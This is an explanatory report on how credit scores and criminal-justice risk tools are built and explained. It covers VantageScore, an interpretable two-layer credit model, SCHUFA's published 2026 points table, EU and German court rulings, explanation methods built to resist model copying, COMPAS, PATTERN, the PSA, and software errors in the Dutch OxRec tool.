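VantageScore is FICO's main competitor, and lenders get its scores through the three national credit bureaus. According to VantageScore (2017), version 4.0 has seven scorecards. Machine learning supplied inputs for one of them, which covers people with dormant files (files not updated in the past six months). People with thin files, such as those with no more than two accounts, have a separate scorecard. In a newsletter, VantageScore's chief executive used "thin file" to include dormant files as well.

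An algorithm searched the credit data for combinations of several kinds of behaviour that predict default. The company's data scientists rewrote the best-performing combinations as fixed scorecard attributes. They also gave each attribute a reason code, a short statement for people whose score the attribute lowers. Because the attributes are fixed, the score does not keep learning after release.

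VantageScore reports a Gini coefficient of 52.1 for version 4.0 among people conventional models do not score, compared with 49.7 for version 3.0. The Gini coefficient rescales AUC so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect ranking gives 100, and these values correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.76 and 0.75. According to the newsletter, version 4.0, "with the use of machine learning", outperformed its predecessor by 10 percent on new accounts and 4.2 percent on existing ones. But version 4.0 also had newer development data and new inputs that track balances and payments over time. The company had also changed the definition of loan performance for the dormant files. The reported gains therefore cannot show how much machine learning contributed.

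VantageScore's overview describes the learned attributes only in general terms, as multi-dimensional and designed mainly for revolving and instalment credit. Readers cannot tell from this whether an attribute combines two facts or ten. Publishing the formula would remove most of the opacity if it combines two, but a formula with ten might still be hard to follow.

According to the overview, upstream scores also have a use unrelated to the dormant files. Preliminary scores assign people with three or more accounts to one of four scorecards. A preliminary score of 600 or less puts someone in the group with a high risk of serious credit problems, and a further score, with a cut-off at 545, selects the scorecard within that group. Someone who had all four tables of points would still need her preliminary scores to know which one applied.

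### A credit model with a readable first stage

In 2018, FICO ran a public competition to explain a model of credit risk. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), including Cynthia Rudin, proposed a two-layer additive risk model instead of a black box. The model has the same two stages as a concept bottleneck model, but both are readable. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) gives a fuller account.

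The data covered about 10,000 home-equity credit lines, with 23 inputs from credit bureau files. The outcome was whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within 24 months, and about half did. The researchers sorted the inputs into ten subscales of one to four related inputs. One subscale, "Trade Open Time", contains the age of the oldest account, the age of the newest and the average time on file. Each subscale is a small scorecard that converts its points into a probability of default, and a second layer combines the ten probabilities:

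rₖ = σ(bₖ + sum of the points in subscale k)

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the b terms are constants. Training keeps every α at zero or above, so a higher risk on a subscale cannot lower the final risk.

A similar restriction ensures that a better value of an input never adds risk. For ExternalRiskEstimate, where higher values mean lower risk, the model adds 0.782 points if the value is below 64, 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81. None of these amounts is negative, so a higher value can't increase the total. The model also subtracts 1.094 points for everyone with a recorded value. A person with a value of 33 meets all four conditions and receives 1.799 points, while a person with 73 meets only the last two and receives 0.269. In the 2018 version, the subscale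 turned the 1.799 points into a default probability of 81.9 percent.

The subscale names do not raise the doubts that apply to bird attributes. "Trade Open Time" is the probability of default computed from only three listed facts, so it cannot contain information about anything else. Training the two layers together could make the subscale outputs less accurate as probabilities, but it would not change their inputs.

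*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* compares the model with standard alternatives, using ten-fold cross-validation. The results below are for models that all received the inputs in the form of yes-or-no ranges:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Single scorecard with all 23 inputs | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| XGBoost, an ensemble of boosted trees | 73.2% | 0.800 |
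| Two-layer neural network | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between folds, so the top few models are effectively tied. The black boxes did worse on the original numbers, with XGBoost falling to 70.9 percent. The single scorecard was almost as accurate as the two-layer model, which suggests that the second layer helps mainly by grouping the inputs for the reader.

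In *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023) judged the two-layer model less favourably. Their best neural network was right 74.75 percent of the time and the two-layer model 74.12 percent. They concluded that the network outperforms it and argued that small gains matter in a market as large as US home lending. But the difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure, and the network itself used inputs recoded by weight of evidence.

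*AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an even simpler competition entry, with two rules of three conditions each, that came close with 72 percent accuracy. It won first place in an evaluation where data scientists had to predict a model's output from its explanations, while FICO gave a separate award to the two-layer model. In the 2021 comparison, a version of the rule model had an AUC of 0.621, so it would rank applicants by risk much less accurately than a scorecard.

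Chen, Lin and colleagues explain the small differences by the quality of the inputs. The inputs already summarised each borrower's history in meaningful quantities, so the algorithm did not have to construct a representation, and most methods perform about equally well in that situation. FICO's own tests support this. On bank card accounts, FICO Score 9 had a KS of 63.2, compared with 64.3 for boosted trees that used the same predictors. FICO has a commercial interest in that result, but the result agrees with the academic comparisons. The scorecards took about 800 hours of work and the boosted trees about 40, so making the model readable here required much more labour but sacrificed little accuracy.

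Neither line of evidence covers raw data such as bank statements, scans or written notes. The home-equity data also contain an opaque input, ExternalRiskEstimate, which the documentation defines as a "consolidated version of risk markers" and Davis and colleagues compare to a FICO score. They found that a single rule, rejecting everyone with a value below 72, was right 70.71 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent for always predicting default. One ready-made risk score therefore provides most of the best models' accuracy, and the other 22 inputs together add three or four percentage points. Davis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this input may not be interpretable by itself.

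The two-layer model shows that a lender with good inputs does not need an opaque method to combine them, but not that the lender can do without opaque inputs. The other 22 inputs also come from credit bureau files and might replace much of what ExternalRiskEstimate contributes, but testing this would require comparing the model with one that leaves that score out. Until someone does, a value of 33 for ExternalRiskEstimate raises the same question as the 0.4 in the loan formula.

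### Scores and lenders' models in 2026

According to NerdWallet's *FICO 10, 10T and BNPL*, most US lenders still use FICO 8, which dates from 2009, for decisions other than mortgages, and FICO 2, 4 or 5 for mortgages. The newer FICO Score 10T adds information on how a person's debts changed over the previous 24 months, but FICO still describes it as a system of several scorecards. Readers cannot tell from that format alone whether experts, a regression or a teacher model set the points.

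In September 2026, the Federal Housing Finance Agency opened VantageScore 4.0 to all lenders that sell loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). That month, 37 percent of applications in Fannie Mae's automated system included a VantageScore 4.0, according to Bolivar (2026, *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*). By late November, the score had over 20 percent of the mortgage securitization market, according to Rodriguez (2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*). The agency aims to fully roll out FICO 10T by September 2028 (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*).

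It is hard to tell from these figures how many mortgage decisions depend on machine-learned attributes. VantageScore 4.0 uses the attributes for dormant files, but an applicant who has been paying a card or car loan has an active file, which goes to a different scorecard. Outsiders can now test the scores more easily because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have released historical data on both VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, covering about 2013 to 2025 (Nunes, 2026, *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*).

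Lenders' own models are harder to observe. In 2021, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* listed a proprietary neural-network technology from the credit bureau Equifax and a proprietary model from the bank Wells Fargo. *A top 5 US bank leverages machine learning*, a promotional case study from the vendor FICO, describes an unnamed bank with some 70 million customers that develops scorecards and machine-learning models side by side. In Europe, rules restrict which internal models banks can use to rate credit risk. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) argues that interpreting a black box after training does not make it transparent enough for those rules, and proposes a hybrid method that begins with such interpretations.

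## What a published credit score tells the person scored

A refused applicant rarely sees the lender's model, but she may get a list of reasons. Lenders and credit agencies usually phrase these as reason codes, such as "too many recent inquiries". With a scorecard they are easy to derive. For each input, the lender subtracts the applicant's points from a reference value:

points lost = reference points − applicant's points

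For each input, the lender subtracts the applicant's points from a reference, which may be the most points anyone can get for that input, the average among all applicants, or the average among applicants who only just passed. The lender then reports the inputs with the largest differences, usually no more than four. The official commentary on Regulation B, the US rule on credit applications, accepts either average.

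In the loan formula, the refused applicant got 80 of a possible 200 points for steady income and 90 of a possible 100 for past bills. Compared with the maximum, she was 120 points short on income and 10 short on bills, so both could appear as reasons. Compared with an average applicant with a = 0.7 and b = 0.8, she was 60 points behind on income and 10 ahead on bills, so only income could appear. A lender can therefore change the reasons it gives by changing the comparison, without changing the score.

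"Income not steady enough" tops the list either way. If overdrafts lowered the upstream model's estimate, that reason is wrong about her income and doesn't tell her that overdrafts were the cause. The problem is worse when the input is itself a risk score, like ExternalRiskEstimate in the home-equity data. The reason then becomes "external risk estimate too low", meaning that one model rates her as risky because another did. Under Regulation B, a lender can't give failure to reach a qualifying score as its only reason, and this reason is hardly more informative.

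If the earlier score is also a scorecard, someone can repeat the subtraction on it to reach recorded facts. A tree ensemble or neural network has no points to subtract, so the lender needs an attribution method or, as at VantageScore, a label written in advance. But a short label for a combination of several behaviours may not show a person which behaviour to change.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

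In March 2026 SCHUFA, a private company and Germany's largest credit agency, published the points behind its new score so that people can do the subtraction themselves. It has data on about 68 million people, and its score can affect whether they get a loan, a flat or a mobile phone contract.

According to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, the old score used about 250 data attributes. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, gives about 100 criteria, perhaps because several attributes can belong to one criterion. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, describes the old method as a logistic regression whose details were largely unknown to the public. Consumers saw a "base score", a percentage meant as general guidance, while companies received one of six scores specific to their industry, so even a complete explanation of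 the base score would not have explained the score a bank had used.

The new score adds up points for twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score and says people can calculate it without statistical expertise. The table applies the published points to a fictional woman who has always paid her bills and moved house nine months ago. The full list of criteria comes from *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), which reproduces it from SCHUFA's website.

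| Criterion | Possible points | Her record | Her points | Points lost against the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment disruptions | 100–264 | None | 264 | 0 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 10 years | 49 | 20 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 5 years | 59 | 22 |
| Age of current address | 0–94 | 9 months | 6 | 88 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | No credit line | 36 | 0 |
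| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | One | 82 | 35 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | Two | 71 | 28 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 | 0 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 | 0 |
| Credit status (record of instalment loans) | 0–19 | No loan | 9 | 10 |
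| Home loan, or guarantee for one | 0–55 | None | 0 | 55 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | On record | 38 | 0 |
| Total | 100–999 | | 741 | 258 |

When her points are compared with the maximum, her four main reasons are, in order, her recent move, the lack of a home loan, the inquiry about a bank account or card, and the two other inquiries. Comparing them with the average would change the order. Suppose the average person gets 50 points for address, 15 for a home loan, 105 for account and card inquiries, and 95 for other inquiries. Her losses would then be 44, 15, 23 and 24 points, and the missing home loan would fall from second place to fourth.

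She can also work out the effect of a decision before she makes it. If she had lived at her previous address for ten years, SCHUFA gave her 63 points for it. With everything else unchanged, moving cut those points to zero and lowered her score from 798 to 735. After seven months she got 6 points back, which raised it to 741.

Some effects are less obvious. SCHUFA awards 24 points to people without a credit card, on the grounds that they pose no credit risk, and none to people in the first six months of their first card. Someone who takes out a first card therefore loses those 24 points and another 35 for the inquiry, a fall of 59. A year later the inquiry no longer counts, but the card brings only 23 points, still one fewer than having no card. (This assumes an older bank account, since a card also counts as a bank contract.)

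A person with an open payment default gets no score, and companies learn only that one or more defaults exist. Once she has settled the debt, she gets 100 points on the criterion for defaults, then 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA deletes company-reported entries three years after settlement, and the criterion can then return to 264 points. SCHUFA also warns that an inquiry from a debt collector lowers the score for twelve months, but does not say by how many points.

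### Complaints after the change

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published by the consumer federation vzbv on 18 June, examines cases that German advice centres recorded from March to May. It describes people whose ratings dropped from "excellent" to "good" or "acceptable" although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. One man had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, yet scored 695. Another wrote that the old system had upgraded him and the new one had sharply downgraded him a day later.

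Several people had asked SCHUFA for an explanation and received general information or nothing. One wanted to correct the recorded age of his address. SCHUFA would do so only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and it did not tell him where the wrong date had come from. The age of the address is worth up to 94 points, so a wrong date can affect the score as much as several real inquiries.

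Other people objected to the criteria themselves. One asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Others said that changing banks to avoid account fees is sensible and should not count against them. Someone whose only bank contract is a ten-year-old account could lose 49 points for the contract and 35 for the inquiry by switching, if SCHUFA no longer counts the closed account.

Advice centres selected these cases because they were striking, and vzbv states in a footnote that they allow no conclusions about how common the problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the population. SCHUFA estimates, Huertas reports, that 83 percent of consumers stay in the same score class, 9 percent move up and 8 percent move down. Eight percent of 68 million people would be more than five million, so the complaints about scores falling without any change in behaviour are plausible.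 One would expect such falls when an agency replaces its formula, because the new formula can put the same records in a different class.

SCHUFA defends the criteria with statistics, saying, for example, that people who have lived at an address only briefly get into payment difficulties more often. According to vzbv, the agency also says it is working on solutions for people who switch contracts. Jäger reports that SCHUFA told critics two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "excellent" score. In August, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* cited a consumer advice centre's view that younger people's complaints are only partly justified.

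The arithmetic limits how high a young person can score. Take a 22-year-old who has just moved, has had an account with an overdraft for four years and has never had a credit card or a loan. With no payment problems, no inquiries and a recorded identity check, he gets 737 points. He can't get the other 262 yet, however reliably he pays.

People who query a score may want to know how SCHUFA computed it, why the criteria have those weights, or how a bank used the result. The points table shows only how the score was computed. The man with €300,000 could have learned from it that savings are not among the criteria, but not whether leaving them out is reasonable.

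### Why an address is worth 94 points

SCHUFA's published reasons explain the direction of each effect but not its size. According to SCHUFA, people with home loans default less often, partly because banks examine them thoroughly before lending. This would explain why a home loan earns points, but not why it earns 55 while 20 years at one address earn 94.

To check the numbers, a reader would need two things the table omits: the default rates in each range, from which she could compute the weight of evidence, and the method SCHUFA used to allow for overlap between criteria. People who request their data from SCHUFA don't receive everything relevant to this check either. Stegmüller reported in *SCHUFA* in July 2026 that the agency leaves out the historical payment data it keeps for testing the new score.

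Default statistics were probably not the only influence on the weights. SCHUFA says it cut the weight of inquiries from 40 percent in the old bank score to about 20 percent because people now shop online and compare offers more often. This is consistent with the table, where the two inquiry criteria account for 216 of the 999 points, or 21.6 percent. SCHUFA describes the change as bringing the score closer to consumers' lives, which suggests that it chose the weight partly by design and not only by statistical fit. That choice may be a good one, but a person who reads only the points cannot separate its effect from that of the data.

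Even an ordinary count can depend on choices that the person scored cannot see. SCHUFA explains that each retailer or phone company decides for itself whether to check a customer's credit, and may do so because she is new, orders unusually often or spends a lot. The number of inquiries from outside banking therefore depends partly on other companies' rules, some of which may come from learned models. She loses all 99 points after four inquiries, even if she pays every bill on time, and she cannot tell from SCHUFA's table what triggered them.

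Knowing the weights also changes how people behave. SCHUFA advises consumers to keep financial products for a long time, to prefer one large loan to several small ones, and to make related applications within 28 days so that the score counts them as one. Some of this advice may make people better at managing debt. But a person who stays with an expensive bank to protect her points is no more likely to repay a loan as a result, and vzbv's cases include people who feel forced to make such choices.

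### What a bank does with the score

In 2026, individuals and companies only partly see the same score, as SCHUFA promises they now do. About a quarter of SCHUFA's business customers used the new score initially, and the agency wanted half to use it by the end of the year. Banks need their supervisor's approval before they switch, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. A customer may therefore see her 741 points while her bank uses an old industry score. A specialist at the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia told Jäger that people cannot tell which score a company applies during the transition.

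In September, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA offers other scores alongside the published one. They include a separate score for mortgages, as Hesse reports, and some are more complex than the twelve-criteria version. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) describes them as invisible to consumers. SCHUFA rejected the charge that it was less transparent than it claimed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), which adds that companies can get extra credit data on request. The points table may therefore not apply to a mortgage, the largest loan most people ever take out, though the extra scores do not make the table wrong.

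Where a bank does use the published score, it often becomes one of several inputs to a second formula, the bank's own. BaFin, the German financial regulator, wrote in 2019 that 40 institutions used internal rating systems to determine capital requirements, and that credit agency scores often enter such ratings in retail banking. Banks may also look at income and regular spending. The woman can explain her 741 completely and still not know how many points it added to the bank's score, or whether a 798 would have changed the decision.

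### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the result. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

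For years, credit agencies could reply that they only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. SCHUFA gave this kind of answer to a woman whose loan application had failed, and withheld the weights as a trade secret. She sued, and in December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. The agency then has obligations of its own. vzbv's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* points out that it is still undefined how strong the influence must be. A score that counts for little in a bank's internal rating might fall below the threshold.

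In Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

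SCHUFA's table does well by this standard, since the woman with 741 points can see how many more she would have had if she hadn't moved. The loan formula shows that an estimate of 0.55 would have been enough, but the applicant supplied bank statements, not an estimate. An explanation in terms of her data would have to say which changes in the statements would have raised the estimate to 0.55, and the readable final layer doesn't show that.

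German courts are still deciding what SCHUFA has to provide. In 2014, the Federal Court of Justice allowed credit agencies to keep their formulas secret. On 21 October 2026, the same court set aside rulings on SCHUFA's duty to explain its scores and sent four cases back to Dresden, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports.

A month later, section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act took effect. Since 20 November, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf 2026, *Schufa*). vzbv calls the section Germany's first comprehensive legal basis for scoring, with requirements for transparency and for the data agencies use, while people still enforce their individual rights under the EU regulation. A list of points lost would be a natural way to meet the disclosure duty for the published score. vzbv had asked in June whether the new rules would reliably cover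 all external credit scores, and the discovery of the mortgage score has made that question more pressing.

### US adverse-action rules

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. If the lender relied on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, normally up to four.

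In 2022, Rohit Chopra, then director of the CFPB, said that "the law gives every applicant the right to a specific explanation", even when a company uses an algorithm it doesn't understand. A later director can withdraw guidance like this, but the duties are in the two statutes, so in 2026 they do not depend on the bureau's current guidance.

These rules guarantee applicants less information than SCHUFA now publishes. A US applicant gets a few reasons but not the number of points behind each, and Regulation B's commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. She can check whether a stated fact is true, but usually cannot calculate what would have changed the outcome. But the reasons apply to the decision she received, while SCHUFA's points table explains a score that a German applicant's bank may not have used.

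### True explanations that reveal little

Lenders have a commercial reason to keep explanations short. A competitor could submit many invented applications and train a copy of the model on the answers, and informative explanations would speed this up. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes explanations that are always true of the model but reveal as little of it as possible.

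Their method works on decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. A model refuses an application if it satisfies all the conditions of at least one rule. Zhong and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that the applicant satisfies. It may also contain other conditions that are true of her. If f_r is the set of conditions in the rule and e the set in the explanation, the requirement is

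f_r ⊆ e

Suppose the model refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, including a 19-year-old applicant. "Income below $5,000" is a faithful explanation, and so is "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under", because the model refuses everyone who meets both conditions. But the longer explanation reveals the outcome for fewer people. If 1,000 people in the data have incomes that low and 40 of them are 20 or under, a competitor learns from the longer explanation how the model treats 40 people instead of 1,000.

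The Faithful Defense method adds a few conditions to an explanation so that as few people as possible match it. Finding the best set of conditions can be slow, so one version adds them one at a time, always choosing the one that excludes the most remaining people. This version excludes at least about 63 percent as many people as the best set would. When an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the lender reuses it so that a competitor learns nothing more.

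Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets, including FICO's home-equity data, against simulated competitors who could each submit 2,000 applications. In all three, the explanations covered fewer refused applicants than the model's own rules or rules with random additions. On the FICO and German credit data, the competitors' copies of the model also usually matched it less well, and sometimes did about as badly as copies made without any explanations. The advantage was less clear on the third dataset. No one in the test data who matched an explanation had been accepted, so the explanations were faithful in the intended sense.

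Yet the 19-year-old could easily conclude, wrongly, that she only has to wait until she is 21. The model would then refuse her again for the same low income. Zhong and colleagues reply that the lender could have split the rule into one for people aged 20 or under and another for older people without changing any decision, and that the longer explanation would then be an exact rule of the model. They would also tell her that other reasons may exist. Their reply is logically correct, but it doesn't help her decide what to change, which is one of the benefits they claim for faithful explanations.

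This kind of explanation also seems to fit poorly with the approach in C-203/22. A statement of how different data would have changed the result has to leave out conditions that made no difference, but Faithful Defense deliberately adds them. A lender could meet both aims better by giving the original rule and accepting that competitors learn more from it. SCHUFA accepted a much larger disclosure when it published all its points. A competitor can easily copy the table, but it would still need SCHUFA's records on 68 million people to calculate their scores.

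## Criminal-justice risk tools, from questionnaire to risk category

Criminal courts, prisons and probation services used point scores long before SCHUFA published its table. Most of their tools have no upstream model. An official enters recorded facts and interview answers, and a sum or short formula turns them into a score. Cut-offs assign the score to a risk category, and a table or guideline matches the category to a recommendation. An agency can publish any of these stages and keep the others secret.

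### One arrest under the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment is public at almost every stage. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a US philanthropy, developed it for courts that decide whether to release people before trial. It needs no interview. Court staff look up nine facts and add up points for three separate predictions:

| Fact | Missing a court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
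|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if also 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 for a conviction of either kind |
| Earlier felony conviction | (included above) | 1 | (included above) |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
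| Missed court dates, past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court date, longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 22-year-old man for stealing a car. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court date last year. He gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points for the risk of missing court, 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 for the risk of a new arrest and 1 + 1 = 2 for the risk of a new violent arrest. A published conversion turns the first two totals into 4 and 5 on scales from 1 to 6. The third total produces only a yes-or-no flag, which requires at least 4 points, so he isn't flagged.

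If the pending charge turns out to belong to someone else with the same name, the defendant's lawyer can show exactly how much the mistake raised his scores. Without the charge, the new-arrest total falls from 7 to 4, and the scaled score from 5 to 3.

The last stage is a decision table, a grid with one scaled score along each side and a recommendation in each cell. The foundation let each jurisdiction fill in the grid. The cell for scores of 4 and 5 might recommend release with a weekly phone call in one county and detention in the next, although both counties use the same points. Where a county publishes its grid, the man can look up his cell. But the grid reflects a local judgement about how much risk justifies how much restriction, a judgement that cannot be derived from arrest statistics. The judge may also depart from the recommendation.

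### COMPAS and its secret weights

COMPAS is a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant). Its questionnaire and risk categories are public, but the company treats the weights used to calculate scores as a trade secret. The investigative newsroom ProPublica published a copy of the questionnaire, which has 137 items answered partly from criminal records and partly from an interview. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the company calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

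In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider such a score at sentencing, within limits. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence from a judge who mentioned his high COMPAS scores. He argued that the secret weights violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The court disagreed, partly because he could check the public records and his own answers, and partly because the judge would have passed the same sentence without the scores. But judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and every report that contains one must warn them that the weights are secret and that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minorities.

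Checking the answers on a risk questionnaire is less useful without knowing the weights. In 2017, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported on Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner denied parole after receiving a high COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer on his form but could not show how much it had raised the score. The Public Safety Assessment's weights are public, so anyone can calculate the effect of a wrong answer with one subtraction.

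The best-known dispute about COMPAS did not require the weights at all. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, compared the scores of several thousand people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Medium or high score, among those not arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
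| Low score, among those arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Arrested again, among those with a medium or high score | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe's researchers replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, 2016) that the last row is what matters to a judge, and that a medium or high score meant about the same thing for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, used an identity that connects the two positions:

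false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of a group that the police arrest again, and v is the share arrested again among those with a medium or high score. For Black defendants this gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 ≈ 0.45, and for White defendants 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 ≈ 0.23. When p differs between groups, an imperfect tool with the same v for each group must differ between them in at least one kind of error rate. Publishing the weights would not have settled the disagreement, which was about which kind of equality a court should want.

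The weights did matter for another of ProPublica's claims. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, ProPublica found Black defendants 45 percent more likely than White defendants to get a medium or high score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct the formula from the Broward data. They found that the score did not seem to be linear in age, contrary to the company's description. After they subtracted a nonlinear age effect, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race. ProPublica's regression had adjusted for age only in three bands: under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45.

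The reconstruction was partial because the researchers lacked many of the questionnaire answers. They could not tell, for instance, why some people with long criminal histories had low scores, though they suspected errors in the data. With published points and the completed forms, they could have checked those cases routinely.

### PATTERN's published points

The US federal prison system scores prisoners with PATTERN, which the Justice Department introduced in 2019 under the First Step Act. It has separate scales for men and women and for general and violent reoffending, all with published points and cut-offs. Prisoners in the minimum and low categories can use credits from prison programmes to leave earlier, so a difference of a few points can change a prisoner's release date.

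Publishing the tool did not prevent mistakes in its use. Reviewers for the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, found errors in an early version, and NPR reported in January 2022 that about 14,000 people had been placed in the wrong risk category. The reviewers also found that the tool overpredicted general reoffending among Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to White prisoners, and underpredicted violent reoffending for some minority groups. Neither problem was visible in the points table. Finding the scoring errors required prisoners' records and the scores they had received, and finding the racial differences in prediction also required data on their later arrests.

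### A public formula and faulty software in the Netherlands

The Dutch probation service had a published formula too, and its software applied the formula wrongly for more than seven years. The service consists of three organisations that advise prosecutors, courts and prisons. From 2018 it used OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, to estimate the chance that a suspect or convicted person would reoffend within one or two years. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, published in February 2026 by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), describes how a case passed through the tool.

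A probation officer first gathers information about the person's work, housing, finances, attitude and so on. The officer then enters thirteen characteristics into OxRec: sex, age, time in detention, whether the current offence was violent, whether an earlier one was, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. Some are matters of record, while others, such as drug misuse, can depend on the officer's judgement.

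Each answer adds a number to a sum or subtracts one from it. OxRec is a Cox model, a kind of regression for the time until an event, and such models usually turn the sum s into a probability in this way:

probability = 1 − S^exp(s)

S is the chance that someone with a sum of zero does not reoffend in the period. On the scale for violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 to the sum and being a woman subtracts 1.364. Since e^0.4117 ≈ 1.51 and e^−1.364 ≈ 0.26, drug misuse raises the estimated rate of violent reoffending by about half and being a woman lowers it by about three quarters. The arithmetic is harder than adding up points, but anyone with a calculator can do it.

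For general reoffending, a probability below 30 percent counts as low, 30 to 50 percent as moderate and above 50 percent as high. For violent reoffending, the cut-offs are 10 and 30 percent. The inspectorate gives the fictional example of a person with a two-year risk of 36 percent for any offence and 7 percent for a violent one. The officer would see those percentages along with the categories "moderate" and "low".

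The same category name can stand for different levels of risk in different tools. Officers also use STATIC-99R, a simple points scale for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Its "high" category begins at a risk of 19.6 percent, which would fall in OxRec's low category for general reoffending. Officers can see the points for every answer in STATIC-99R, but not a percentage. OxRec gives them a percentage without showing how much each answer contributed to it.

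The officer compares the OxRec result with a structured judgement of the case and may depart from the result if they give reasons. No table converts the risk category into advice. The report to the court then includes both the percentage and the category. The inspectorate found references to OxRec in 97 published rulings.

### Three defects and two missing variables

When the inspectors read the source code, they found three defects, all of which had been there since 2018:

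- The software used the formula for detained people on people who had not been detained, and the other way round. This raised the estimated risk of people outside detention and lowered that of detainees.
- It classed people who had spent less than six months in detention as not detained. Because of the swap, they nevertheless got the right formula.
- On the scale for general reoffending, it added 0.512 for drug misuse, although the published value is 0.571.

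The small error in the value for drug misuse could change a person's risk category. In the usual Cox formula, it would have turned a correct estimate of 31 percent into about 29.5, moving the person from moderate to low. The defect concerning short detention was harmless only while the swap remained, because correcting the swap alone would have applied the wrong formula to the people that defect affected.

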